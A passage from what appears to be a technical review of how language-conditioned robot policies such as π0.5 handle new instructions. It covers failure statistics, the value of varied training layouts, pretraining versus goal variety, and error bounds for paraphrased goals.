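The policies processed the new words but seldom acted on them. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the policies' internal activity, and these accurately identified the object named in the instruction even though the robot reached for another.

Chen and colleagues compared 381 of π0.5's attempts at modified tasks with its training demonstrations. In 52% of attempts the robot repeated the original task, in 15% it did another task it had been trained on, and in 27% it did what was asked or came close. Only 4% showed no coherent pattern. The switches to another trained task show that the instruction had some influence, but the robot used it to select a familiar routine instead of combining it with the scene.

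The robot's vision still guided the routine. In nine trials, the team swapped the target with another object, then moved that object 10 cm from the target's old place. The robot followed it to the new position every time, although the instruction named the target.

Chen and colleagues explain this with an argument much like the one about the Bellman equation. The Object suite has ten scenes with six objects each, which gives 60 pairs of scene and target, and the demonstrations cover ten of those pairs. A policy could use the sentence to find the named object in the scene, or it could select a memorised routine from the sentence alone or from the scene alone. All three policies fit the ten demonstrated pairs, so training error can't be used to distinguish them. The robots learned by imitation rather than Bellman backups, so the missing link between goals isn't specific to value learning.

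The remedy is to train on data that only the intended policy fits. The team collected 400 demonstrations on a real robot arm in one layout and another 400 spread over four layouts, where the same instruction required different movements. With objects in new positions, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials after training on one layout and 30 of 40 after training on four. When each training update also paired demonstrations of the same instruction in different layouts, it succeeded in 35 of 40.

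The benefit was mostly limited to what the new data varied. In simulation, similar data raised average success from 36% to 59% when objects swapped places, but only from 21% to 28% when the task changed. Training on scenes with varied destinations reduced how often the robot wrongly completed the original placement, from 29 to 3 of 30 trials with a new destination. But the robot still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object, because every training instruction in that suite was about a bowl.

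### Pretraining and practice on many goals

A model could succeed on new instructions because of what it learned beforehand from text and images, or because it practiced on many goals. Several studies varied one of these and kept the other fixed.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT instead of random word vectors | Reinforcement learning | Synonyms in "find" instructions | 49% to 77% |
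| 100 negated objects in training instead of 6 | No pretraining | Negation of new objects | 40% to 78% |
| Analogies between goals | Reinforcement learning, no pretraining | New pairs of command and object | 34.8% to 99.5% |
| Four layouts instead of one | Pretrained π0.5, 400 demonstrations | New positions | 3 to 30 of 40 trials |

The evidence favours pretraining for handling instructions that contain new words. Practice with "car" cannot teach an agent that "vehicle" means something similar, but a language model has already learned this from text. Myers and colleagues' robot also depended on CLIP's pretrained weights.

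Varied training matters more than pretrained language knowledge for new combinations of familiar commands and objects. The agents in the 2017 and 2019 studies handled such combinations well without language pretraining. π0.5 and GR00T started with far more knowledge of words and images, but they usually picked up the wrong object when the instruction changed.

The studies give less reason to credit reinforcement learning itself. Varied practice also helped in the four-layout experiment, which used imitation. When Chen and colleagues trained their simulated policies further by reinforcement learning, the version with varied data kept much of its advantage, so the extra practice did not make up for the missing variety. None of the four comparisons varies pretraining and the range of goals together, so they don't show whether a pretrained model needs fewer goals.

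### Guarantees for new goals

Guaranteeing performance on a new goal requires an assumption about how that goal relates to the trained ones. Suppose the word "teapot" never appears in training and the kitchen contains two unfamiliar objects. Either could be the teapot, and the training data would be the same in both cases. Any method that relies only on those data must therefore be wrong in at least one case.

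The guarantees for the Boolean task algebra assume, for example, that tasks differ only in their end states, and those for successor features assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features. Both apply only after a sentence has been translated into a formula or a set of weights, so they don't cover errors in that translation.

For a network that reads the sentence directly, a simple guarantee follows if similar sentences have similar values. Suppose the learned values for a trained instruction $g$ are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, and $d$ is the distance between the vectors for $g$ and a new instruction $g'$. If the true values change by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the learned values by at most $\hat L$, then

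$$\big|\hat Q(s,a,g') - Q^*(s,a,g')\big| \le \epsilon + (L + \hat L)\,d$$

The agent still chooses the best action if that action's true value exceeds every other action's by more than twice this bound. In cell 3 of the corridor, with cell 5 as the goal, stepping right is worth 0.171 more than stepping left. If $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $L + \hat L = 1$, a new wording of that goal at a distance of 0.05 has an error of at most 0.07. Twice that is 0.14, which is less than 0.171, so the agent is certain to step right. At a distance of 0.1 the bound is 0.12, and twice that is 0.24, so the choice is no longer guaranteed.

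A paraphrase can meet this condition if the network gives it nearly the same vector as the original. But "move the pan to the left" and "move the pan to the right" differ by one word and require opposite movements. If their vectors are close together, $L$ must be large, and the bound becomes useless. Negation has the same problem. After training on only six negated objects, the agent in the 2019 study more often went to the object it should have avoided than to the other one.

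If future instructions come from the same distribution as the test instructions, the test also provides a statistical guarantee. With 1,000 independent test instructions, the measured success rate is within about 4 percentage points of the true average, with 95% confidence. This guarantee covers only the average, not whether the robot will carry out a particular new request. It no longer applies if users ask for different kinds of things from those in the test.
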